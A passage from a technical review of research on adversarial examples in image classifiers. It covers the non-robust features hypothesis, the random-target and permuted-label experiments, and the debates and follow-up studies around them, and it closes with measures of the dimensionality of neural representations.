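| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on nine equally common classes. The networks also scored well above this on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected, with 55% for random targets and 44% for permuted labels. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on quirks of the much-used original test set.

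The permuted set is stronger evidence that classifiers rely on non-robust features, even though training on it gives lower accuracy. In the random-target set, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label before the attack, so a network could learn from any faint trace of the target class's robust features that the perturbation adds. In the permuted set, the visible content strongly predicts an incorrect label. A network that relied on it would learn to call cats "deer" and would get almost every normal test image wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must have learned from something in the perturbations strongly enough to overcome the misleading visible content.

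The two-number example from the previous section shows how this can happen. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have means $y$ and $0.2y$ and variances 1 and 0.01, and the budget is 0.3. With two classes, permuting the labels means setting $t = -y$. The most accurate classifier has weights (1, 20), so an attack on it uses nearly the whole budget on $x_2$ and moves its mean from $0.2y$ to about $-0.1y$. In terms of $t$, the means are now about $-t$ and $0.1t$. The best classifier for these data has weights of about (−1, 10). Its weight on $x_1$ has the wrong sign for the original labels, but its weight on $x_2$ has the right sign, and it labels 76% of clean inputs correctly even though every training label was wrong.

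If the attack targets the most robust classifier instead, it lowers the mean of $x_1$ to $0.77y$ and that of $x_2$ to almost zero, but it can't reverse either coordinate. A new classifier then learns exactly the opposite of the robust one and scores 12% on clean inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues saw the same contrast in real networks. They built two versions of the permuted set, one with a standard network and one with a robust network, trained classifiers on each, and scored them against both the correct and the permuted test labels.

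| Network attacked to build the permuted set | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new classifier mostly learned the permutation when the perturbations came from a robust network. When they came from a standard network, it relied on the non-robust features more often than the robust ones, although both predicted the training labels. This comparison may exaggerate how much networks rely on non-robust features in ordinary training, because PGD pushes every image in the permuted set towards its target class, whereas non-robust features probably vary more in strength across natural photographs.

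### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture or training data. If both networks learned the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those features should affect both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation on five architectures. They trained each one on the permuted set built with a standard ResNet-50 and used its accuracy on normal test images as a rough guide to how readily that architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the permuted set were fooled more often, even when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended wrong class.

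Five architectures is a small sample, and some other property, such as similarity to a ResNet-50, could affect both measurements. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. A new network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. Engstrom and colleagues added this dataset to their plot of learning against transfer and found that it fitted the trend. They accept that some adversarial examples do not use useful features. These examples, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls "adversarial bugs", limit how much the feature account can explain.

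### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much of the result could come from faint robust features in the perturbations. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixels as features. Because these features are linear, their robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25 can be checked exactly, without running an attack. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only those ten features, and tested it on normal images.

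On the random-target set, the robust features alone gave 23.5% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. On the permuted set they gave 6.81%, below guessing, so Goh found no leakage there. Goh describes the first number as a weak lower bound, since non-linear robust features might recover more. (The article compares it with a total of 88%, but that matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.)

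In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage is possible in the random-target set and said this was one reason they had made the permuted set. Their example was a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature's correlation with them starts at zero and the attack can raise it to 0.1. A network can learn from this weak signal because no stronger correlation opposes it. If the labels are swapped, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates the class opposite to the assigned label.

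The results from robust networks fit Goh's finding. When Ilyas and colleagues built the random-target set by attacking a robust network, a new classifier trained on it reached 25.2% accuracy on normal test images, while one trained on the permuted version reached 5.8%. A network can therefore learn from perturbations that act mainly on robust features when the labels are random, so the 63.3% figure overstates what non-robust features contribute on their own.

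### Is it just distillation?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, so that it still made many mistakes, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. He then trained a new ResNet-18 on only the 18,768 images that the first network had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set, compared with 63.1% for the first.

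He got an even stranger result with images from another task. He trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these labeled pictures classified 91.04% of MNIST's test digits correctly. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match MNIST raised this to 94.5%.

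Wallace's explanation is distillation, a known technique in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about how that network makes decisions. On this view, training on adversarial examples is another way to copy a network, and its success doesn't depend on anything special in the perturbations. Wallace also gave a small example with no real pattern to learn, in which he assigned random labels to 32 random points in the plane and trained a network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels, compared with an average of 16 for guessing.

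Engstrom and colleagues replied that their result holds across architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. It could be copying the features the old network uses, but they regard that as a restatement of their own hypothesis. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a new network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps a little on real frogs. If the old network's features did not generalise to new images, copying them would not help the new network generalise either. They also pointed to Nakkiran's dataset. The original network gives every example in it the assigned wrong label, just as it does for ordinary PGD examples, but a new network learns nothing useful from it, so distillation alone doesn't explain the difference between the two datasets.

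The labels also come from different sources in the two experiments. In Wallace's datasets, the labels are the first network's predictions, so they depend on the content of each image. In the permuted set, the fixed order of classes determines the labels, and the first network affects only the perturbations. Without the perturbations, a network trained on this set would learn only the permutation. So Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself a sign of non-robust features, but they don't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

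### Theories of learning from perturbations

The first theory of why this kind of training works came from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They study a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal when treated as vectors. An earlier theorem states that such a network, if trained for long enough, labels an input $z$ by the sign of

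$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive. In effect, each of the $N$ training images votes for its own class, with a weight that depends on how similar it is to $z$.

The gradient of $F$ is the vector $v = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$. To push an image towards the target $t$, the attacker adds $\varepsilon t\, v / \|v\|$. This perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its correct label. It contains information about the whole dataset, even though it can look like noise.

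A second network then trains on the perturbed images with their target labels $t_n$. If the perturbed images are also nearly orthogonal, it labels $z$ by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\|v\|}$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's positive weights. The first term comes from the images and their wrong labels. The second comes from the perturbations. Each perturbation contains a factor $t_n$ and its label is also $t_n$, so the two cancel and leave the decision rule of the original network.

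When the targets are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test input of dimension $d$ that is slightly similar to all the training images, the first term is at most of order $d/N$, while the second is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$. With enough training images, the second term is larger and the two networks agree. They may disagree on an input that closely resembles a few training images and is unlike the rest.

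The orthogonality assumption limits the perturbation budget ε to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, which shrinks as the dataset grows, while budgets used in practice do not. It also leaves the permuted set largely unexplained. Suppose all labels are flipped, the training images are exactly orthogonal, and each image has length $\sqrt{d}$ and the same weight. The second term then outweighs the first only if ε exceeds $\sqrt{d/N}$, but the theorem's conditions keep ε below about $0.58\sqrt{d/N}$. Kumano and colleagues do discuss flipped labels, but they also assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is close to what the permuted experiment was meant to show.

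They also repeated the 2019 experiments on more datasets. The table gives their results for ℓ2 perturbations, including results for a version that adds the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs.

| Test set | Random targets | Permuted labels | Perturbations on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

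The CIFAR-10 result for permuted labels is close to the original 43.7%. Training on noise images rules out that the new network learns from visible objects, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture. Networks trained on noise still learned something on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Results on the permuted sets depend on the kind of attack. When the attacker could change only a few pixels of an MNIST digit, accuracy was 0.71%, so the network had almost entirely learned the wrong labels.

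In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), the same team dropped the orthogonality assumption and the limit on the budget. The new theory works for any data distribution, any training time and a one-step gradient attack, but it needs a very wide hidden layer. In a wide enough network, each weight moves so little during training that almost every hidden unit stays active or inactive on the same inputs as at the start. For the simplest loss, the direction of the perturbation on an image $x_n$ is then

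$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n$$

where $T$ is the training time and $\xi_n$ is a remainder that matters less as $T$ and the input dimension grow. For a network that sets negative values to zero, $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit is active on both images. Similar images share more active units, so they have more influence on each other's perturbations.

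The main theorem, again for random targets, gives three conditions under which the second network agrees with the first on an input $z$. Each network has a simplified decision function, a weighted vote like $F$. The first two conditions are that each function is far enough from zero at $z$, and the third is that both have the same sign there. More input dimensions make the first two easier to meet. Larger budgets, more data and longer training help only up to a point. The third tends to hold when $z$ is similar to the training images of one class and dissimilar to those of the other.

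The required width grows with the square of the input dimension, which for CIFAR-10 is about 9.4 million before any constants. In tests on artificial data with 100 dimensions, about 100 hidden units were enough, so the bound may be much larger than necessary. A more serious limitation is that neither theory describes how a perturbation would encode the complex features that deep networks compute. In both theories, the perturbations carry weighted sums of the training images themselves, which are low-level pixel patterns. The 2024 theories also don't distinguish robust from non-robust features. They explain how a small perturbation can carry enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from, but the evidence that this information is non-robust still comes mainly from the permuted-label experiments.

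## Do non-robust features explain all adversarial examples?

The permuted-label experiments show that a perturbation can carry information that helps a new network classify normal photographs. They don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Useful non-robust features exist in ordinary image datasets.
- They cause some adversarial examples.
- They cause all adversarial examples.

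The 2019 paper's abstract attributes adversarial examples directly to non-robust features, so many readers took it to claim that they cause all of them. But in a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out other causes. Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. A bug here is a flaw in a trained network, such as overfitting to a limited training set, that corresponds to nothing predictive in new data. Their practical conclusion needs only the claim about some adversarial examples: if attacks can exploit useful features, fixing bugs will not be enough to make networks robust. (Another proposed cause is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions.)

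### Adversarial examples that teach nothing about the classes

An ordinary attack may add features of the target class as a side effect. Nakkiran gives the example of perturbing a picture of a dog so that a classifier labels it a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient towards "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer.

To avoid this, Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 $f$ on CIFAR-10, along with ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ that differed only in their random starting weights. Each PGD step then reduced the loss

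$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the correct one. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one.

Nakkiran tested whether the resulting examples also fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. He then repeated the permuted-label experiment with them.

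| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | New network trained on the examples: agreement with correct labels | Agreement with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the original network $f$ almost every time, but they rarely transferred, and a network trained on them learned the permuted labels. The second term of the loss probably contributes in two ways. It discourages features of the target class, and it also rewards making the correct class more recognisable to the ten other networks, which would help a new network learn the permuted labels. Even so, $f$ has a weakness that networks with the same architecture and training data do not share, so useful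 features that all these networks learn can't explain it.

Bugs can also arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were entirely black or entirely white, coded as −1 and +1, added noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell the two colours apart under any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.9. But once a ResNet-18 had fitted 10,000 of these images with 99.9% accuracy, a change of 0.01 could flip its prediction on almost every test image. After one epoch of training, the network was still robust. Nakkiran's explanation is that fitting the mislabelled images forces the network to predict different labels for very similar inputs, so its output has to change steeply.

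Whether this dataset has no non-robust features depends on how such features are defined. Nakkiran argues that under the 2019 definition every dataset has them, since for any robust feature there is a non-robust function that agrees with it on all the data. He considers that definition vacuous, and claims only that the black and white images have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition based on the data alone. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the dataset as a demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples.

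### How common are bugs?

Nakkiran built adversarial bugs on purpose, so that work doesn't show how often ordinary attacks find them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes measuring this by using other networks to distinguish bugs from examples that exploit non-robust features.

For each attacked network, the researchers trained four more with different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They measured how much this average changed between the original image and the adversarial one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then divided the result by the average distance between clean images from the same two classes. A score of 1 means that the average output differs about as much between the original and the adversarial image as between, say, a typical cat and a typical dog. A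 score near 0 means that the average output barely changes, so the example exploits a weakness of the attacked network alone.

Two checks support this interpretation. The team repeated Nakkiran's construction, and training on the resulting permuted set gave 7.8% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples. They also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training, and 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples still received the target label. Of the non-transferring examples, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

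The table shows results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step ℓ∞ attack. It uses the loosest of the three score cut-offs the study reports, which counts a successful attack as a bug if it scores below 0.1. Each cell gives robust accuracy first, then the share of bugs among successful attacks.

| Budget | Standard network | Standard network with SAM | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
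| 1/255 | 66.5%, 64.3% | 79.1%, 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7%, 39.6% | 7.5%, 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7%, 14.5% | 0.7%, 3.8% | 78.8%, 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7%, 0.2% | 0.6%, 0.2% | 61.6%, 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2%, 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4%, 3.5% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks at 1/255 are bugs, but almost none are at 8/255. The same bugs still exist at 8/255, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. PGD tends to find feature-based examples instead once the budget is large enough, so the percentages apply to the adversarial examples this attack finds, not to all those that exist.

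Bugs make up a larger share of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255, but far fewer attacks on it succeed. Multiplying the share of bugs by the attack success rate shows that attacks produce bugs for at most about 14% of test images, compared with up to 38% for the standard network at only 3/255. The share of bugs also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, 9.4% of successful attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255 were bugs.

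The column for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) suggests that bugs and non-robust features need different remedies. SAM minimises the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights during training, whereas adversarial training perturbs the images. Earlier work had suggested that SAM makes networks learn more robust features. In this study, SAM greatly reduced the share of bugs, but the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changed the features averaged 0.013, the same as for ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

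The metric relies on networks with different starting weights learning the same features. If one network learns a useful feature that the other four miss, the metric will classify an attack on that feature as a bug. The researchers also expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a spectrum, so any cut-off between them is somewhat arbitrary.

### Are non-robust features "real" features?

A different challenge accepts that non-robust features help ordinary classifiers but denies that they capture anything real about the images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of training, not just when a network learns from labels. They tested three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which the network trains on images without labels:

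- In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

Li and colleagues built robustified and non-robust datasets as Ilyas and colleagues had, by matching the representations of a robust or a standard network. They trained each kind of network on these images, then fitted a linear classifier to its representations and tested it on normal images. The table gives the resulting accuracies as a fraction of the same method's accuracy when trained on the original images.

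| Dataset | Features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features were slightly more useful than the robust ones for supervised learning, but much less useful for the other three methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They compare these features to backdoors, meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training images so that a network associates them with a class.

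The comparison with backdoors is only partly right. A backdoor pattern is absent from untouched photographs, so learning it doesn't help to classify them. Networks trained on the non-robust datasets do classify untouched photographs well, so what they learn must also be present in those photographs.

The poor self-supervised results may also have a simpler explanation. In the non-robust CIFAR-10 set, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label, and the useful signal is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5. A network trained to fill in missing pixels gains little from representing this signal, because ignoring it adds at most 0.25 to the squared error summed over all 3,072 values. If the network doesn't represent the signal, the linear classifier can't use it, however well it predicts the label.

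Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when another contrastive network learned from them, but between 10% and 19% when the other methods did. This suggests that non-robust features exist for contrastive learning too, but differ from those the other methods use. Features from a masked-modelling network were weak for every method, giving 22.19% accuracy with masked modelling and 21.65% with contrastive learning.

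Adversarial examples transferred poorly between training methods as well. On CIFAR-10, attacking the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas attacking the usual cross-entropy loss lowered it to 0.78%. Part of this gap comes from the form of the attack, since a simpler version that only pushed the image's representation away from its original position lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

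In this paper, "real" means useful to several training methods, which is a stricter condition than correlation with the label. The results show that many non-robust features don't meet this condition, which limits how general they are. These features may still predict labels, and attacks on ordinary classifiers may still use them.

### Does the robustness from robustified data survive AutoAttack?

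The 2019 team used PGD to measure the robustness of networks trained on robustified images, but PGD can overstate robustness. Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack and reported quite different results in two versions of their paper. In the conference version, a ResNet-18 trained on robustified CIFAR-10 had 15.71% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but only 3.65% under AutoAttack. In a later revision, the AutoAttack figure is 18.93%.

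In the revision, data augmentation also raised accuracy under AutoAttack substantially, from 8.24% without any to 19.49% with random flips and crops, and to 20.76% with random colour changes added. The last two figures are close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD for a ResNet-50 at the same budget, so the original result seems to hold up.

Self-supervised networks gained almost no robustness from training on robustified images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, their accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.23% and 2.73%, about the same as after training on the original images. Li and colleagues conclude that removing non-robust features from the data is not enough, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model.

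Bugs could be that missing source, but *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports evidence against this. Its ResNet-50 trained on robustified images had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Even by the loosest cut-off, only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs (40.3% at 3/255), so most attacks changed features that the other networks also used. When the team used this network as the filter for a second round of robustification, the new images mostly looked like their random starting images, as they do when the filter is a standard network. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones.

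### Non-robust features as parts of meaningful patterns

One reason robustified images might still contain non-robust features is that robust and non-robust features overlap. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish two possible kinds of non-robust features. Some might be artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with what people see. Others might respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which a small perturbation could change without changing the dog's shape. Springer and colleagues call the second kind entangled with robust features.

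To test for entanglement, they trained networks on the random-target and permuted sets, where mainly non-robust features predict the correct class, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should be useful. If all non-robust features were separate artefacts, a network trained on random targets should do no better than chance. One trained on permuted labels should do worse than chance, because it has also learned to link robust features to the wrong classes. The ranges in the table cover filter networks with ℓ2 training budgets from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 is a low-resolution version of Restricted ImageNet.

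| Dataset | Training set | Normal test images | Robustified test images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Permuted labels | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 | Random targets | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | Permuted labels | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

All the results are above chance. The permuted rows matter most because leaked robust features can't explain them, and their effect is small on CIFAR-10 and clearer on ImageNet-9. The test depends on the robustified images having no non-robust features of their own, which the 2026 results make doubtful. But if adding robust features to an image tends to add non-robust ones too, that is also a form of entanglement.

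Springer and colleagues also tested whether different networks learn the same robust features. They robustified the CIFAR-10 test set using several filter networks and measured how well a separately trained standard ResNet-50 classified the results. Its accuracy was 58.3% with a standard filter network. With filter networks trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, its accuracy was 79.9%, 75.1%, 69.2% and 56.3%, respectively. Accuracy was highest at a budget of 1/32.

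They interpret this as evidence that robust features are more universal, meaning that networks share them more. The pattern holds only for mildly robust filter networks and disappears at a budget of 1. The comparison with the standard filter is also not quite fair, because a small change to an image is enough to match a standard network's representation. The resulting images still look like their random starting images, which may mislead the network being tested.

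Attacks with a fixed budget avoid that problem, and they support the same conclusion. Springer and colleagues made adversarial examples with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and tested them on standard networks with other architectures. Targeted examples made for a standard ResNet-50 rarely produced the intended class, but those made for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of about 1/16 succeeded much more often. If networks do share non-robust features less than robust ones, the 2026 metric probably counts some non-robust features as bugs, because it treats whatever the other four networks miss as a bug.

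### Non-robust features in medical images

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to five MedMNIST datasets: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). The researchers used small convolutional networks on 32 × 32 images and reported balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

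They first repeated the random-target experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The new networks did much better than chance on all five datasets. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. They did not build a permuted set, so faint robust features in the perturbations may account for part of this accuracy.

They also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on normal test images and on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast. The two datasets below show the largest differences the paper quotes.

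| Dataset | Network | Normal images | Corrupted images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarially trained | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarially trained | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except on PneumoniaMNIST, where it did not help. The researchers attribute both effects to non-robust features. If they are right, those features are useful only when new images resemble the training images.

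The experiment does not isolate that cause, because adversarial training has effects besides changing which features a network uses, such as protecting against bugs. The team also did not train the standard networks on corrupted images, and they note that doing so might narrow the gap. They did not test natural shifts, such as images from another hospital, which would matter more when choosing which kind of network to use in a clinic.

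### Which claims the results bear on

| Source | Useful non-robust features exist | They cause some adversarial examples | They cause all adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran | Supports, through the ordinary PGD results | Supports, through the same results | Contradicts |
| *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | Supports | Supports, especially at larger budgets | Contradicts |
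| Li and colleagues | Supports for supervised learning, but disputes that the features are "real" | Not tested directly | Argues against, though leftover non-robust features may explain the result |
| Springer and colleagues | Supports, and suggests that some are parts of meaningful patterns | Supports | Not tested |
| *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* | Supports for medical images, with possible leakage | Supports, with the same reservation | Not tested |

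## How is the geometry of a representation measured?

The experiments so far tested features by their effects, such as whether they help a new network classify normal photographs. Geometric studies measure the representations themselves, often summarizing them with a single number called "the dimension". Several definitions of dimension are in use, and they can give conflicting results for the same network.

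### From activations to an eigenspectrum

Suppose we show $n$ images to a network and record the activations at one layer. This gives a matrix $X$ with one row per image and one column per neuron. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, it has 10,000 rows and 512 columns. We subtract each column's mean, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero, and compute the covariance matrix

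$$C = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X$$

The eigenvectors of $C$, called principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along its direction, and the eigenvalues in descending order form the eigenspectrum. The eigenvalues are all equal if the activations form a ball, and the first is much larger than the rest if they form a cigar shape.

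### Three ways to count dimensions

The **participation ratio** is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $D$ if $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank of the matrix by one but barely changes the participation ratio, so Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe it as a soft count in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

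The **effective rank** treats each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The **95% count** is the smallest number of principal components that together hold at least 95% of the variance.

Suppose network A has eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They sum to 14 and their squares sum to 104, so the participation ratio is $196/104 = 1.9$. The shares are 0.71 for the first component and 0.07 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.99 and an effective rank of 2.7. The first four components hold 13/14 of the variance, or 92.9%, so the 95% count is 5. Network B has eigenvalues 6, 6, 1, 0 and 0.

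| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Effective rank | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 95% count | 5 | 3 |

B has more dimensions than A by the participation ratio but fewer by the other two measures. Both rankings are correct, because B spreads most of its variance over two directions instead of one, while A has more directions with a little variance.

Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that the participation ratio and the effective rank belong to one family of measures, based on a generalised entropy of order $q$. The effective rank has order 1 and the participation ratio has order 2. Higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalues. At infinite order, the measure is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 1.4 for A and 2.2 for B. Del Giudice recommends order 1 for general use and order 2 for a more conservative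 estimate.

"Effective rank" can be ambiguous. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines it using a matrix's singular values. This definition gives the formula above when it is applied to the covariance matrix. If it is applied directly to the activation matrix, it uses the square roots of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, and A's effective rank becomes 4.3 instead of 2.7.

### The power-law exponent

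In large layers, the eigenvalues often fall roughly as a power of their position in the list:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, so the eigenvalues decay faster when $\alpha$ is larger. For 512 eigenvalues that follow the law exactly, the participation ratio is about 282 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 28 when $\alpha$ is 1, and 2.5 when $\alpha$ is 2.

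Real spectra follow a power law only over part of their range, so researchers must choose where to fit the line. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) recorded each layer's activations on 2,816 ImageNet images and fitted the line to components 10 to 999, which leaves out the nine components with the most variance. Multiplying only the first eigenvalue in the α = 1 example by ten lowers the participation ratio from 28 to 2.5, but a fit that starts at the tenth component still gives an α of 1.

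A single exponent may also be the wrong description. Earlier work on the mouse visual cortex found an exponent of about 1, but *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) corrected for noise and found that two exponents fit better. According to *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, they are about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and 1.2 for the rest.

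### Intrinsic dimension

A covariance matrix describes only linear structure. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, but the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle specifies each point's position.

The usual estimate, TwoNN, comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points near a given one are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball $x$ times smaller in radius has $x^{-d}$ of the volume, so

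$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

Taking logarithms gives a straight line through the origin whose slope is $d$. The procedure is:

1. Compute $r_2/r_1$ for every point and sort the ratios.
2. For each ratio, find the share of points with a larger one.
3. Plot minus the logarithm of that share against the logarithm of the ratio.
4. Fit a line through the origin and read off its slope.

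Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. They leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios because a few outliers can dominate the fit. On a heavy-tailed dataset with 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without that 10%.

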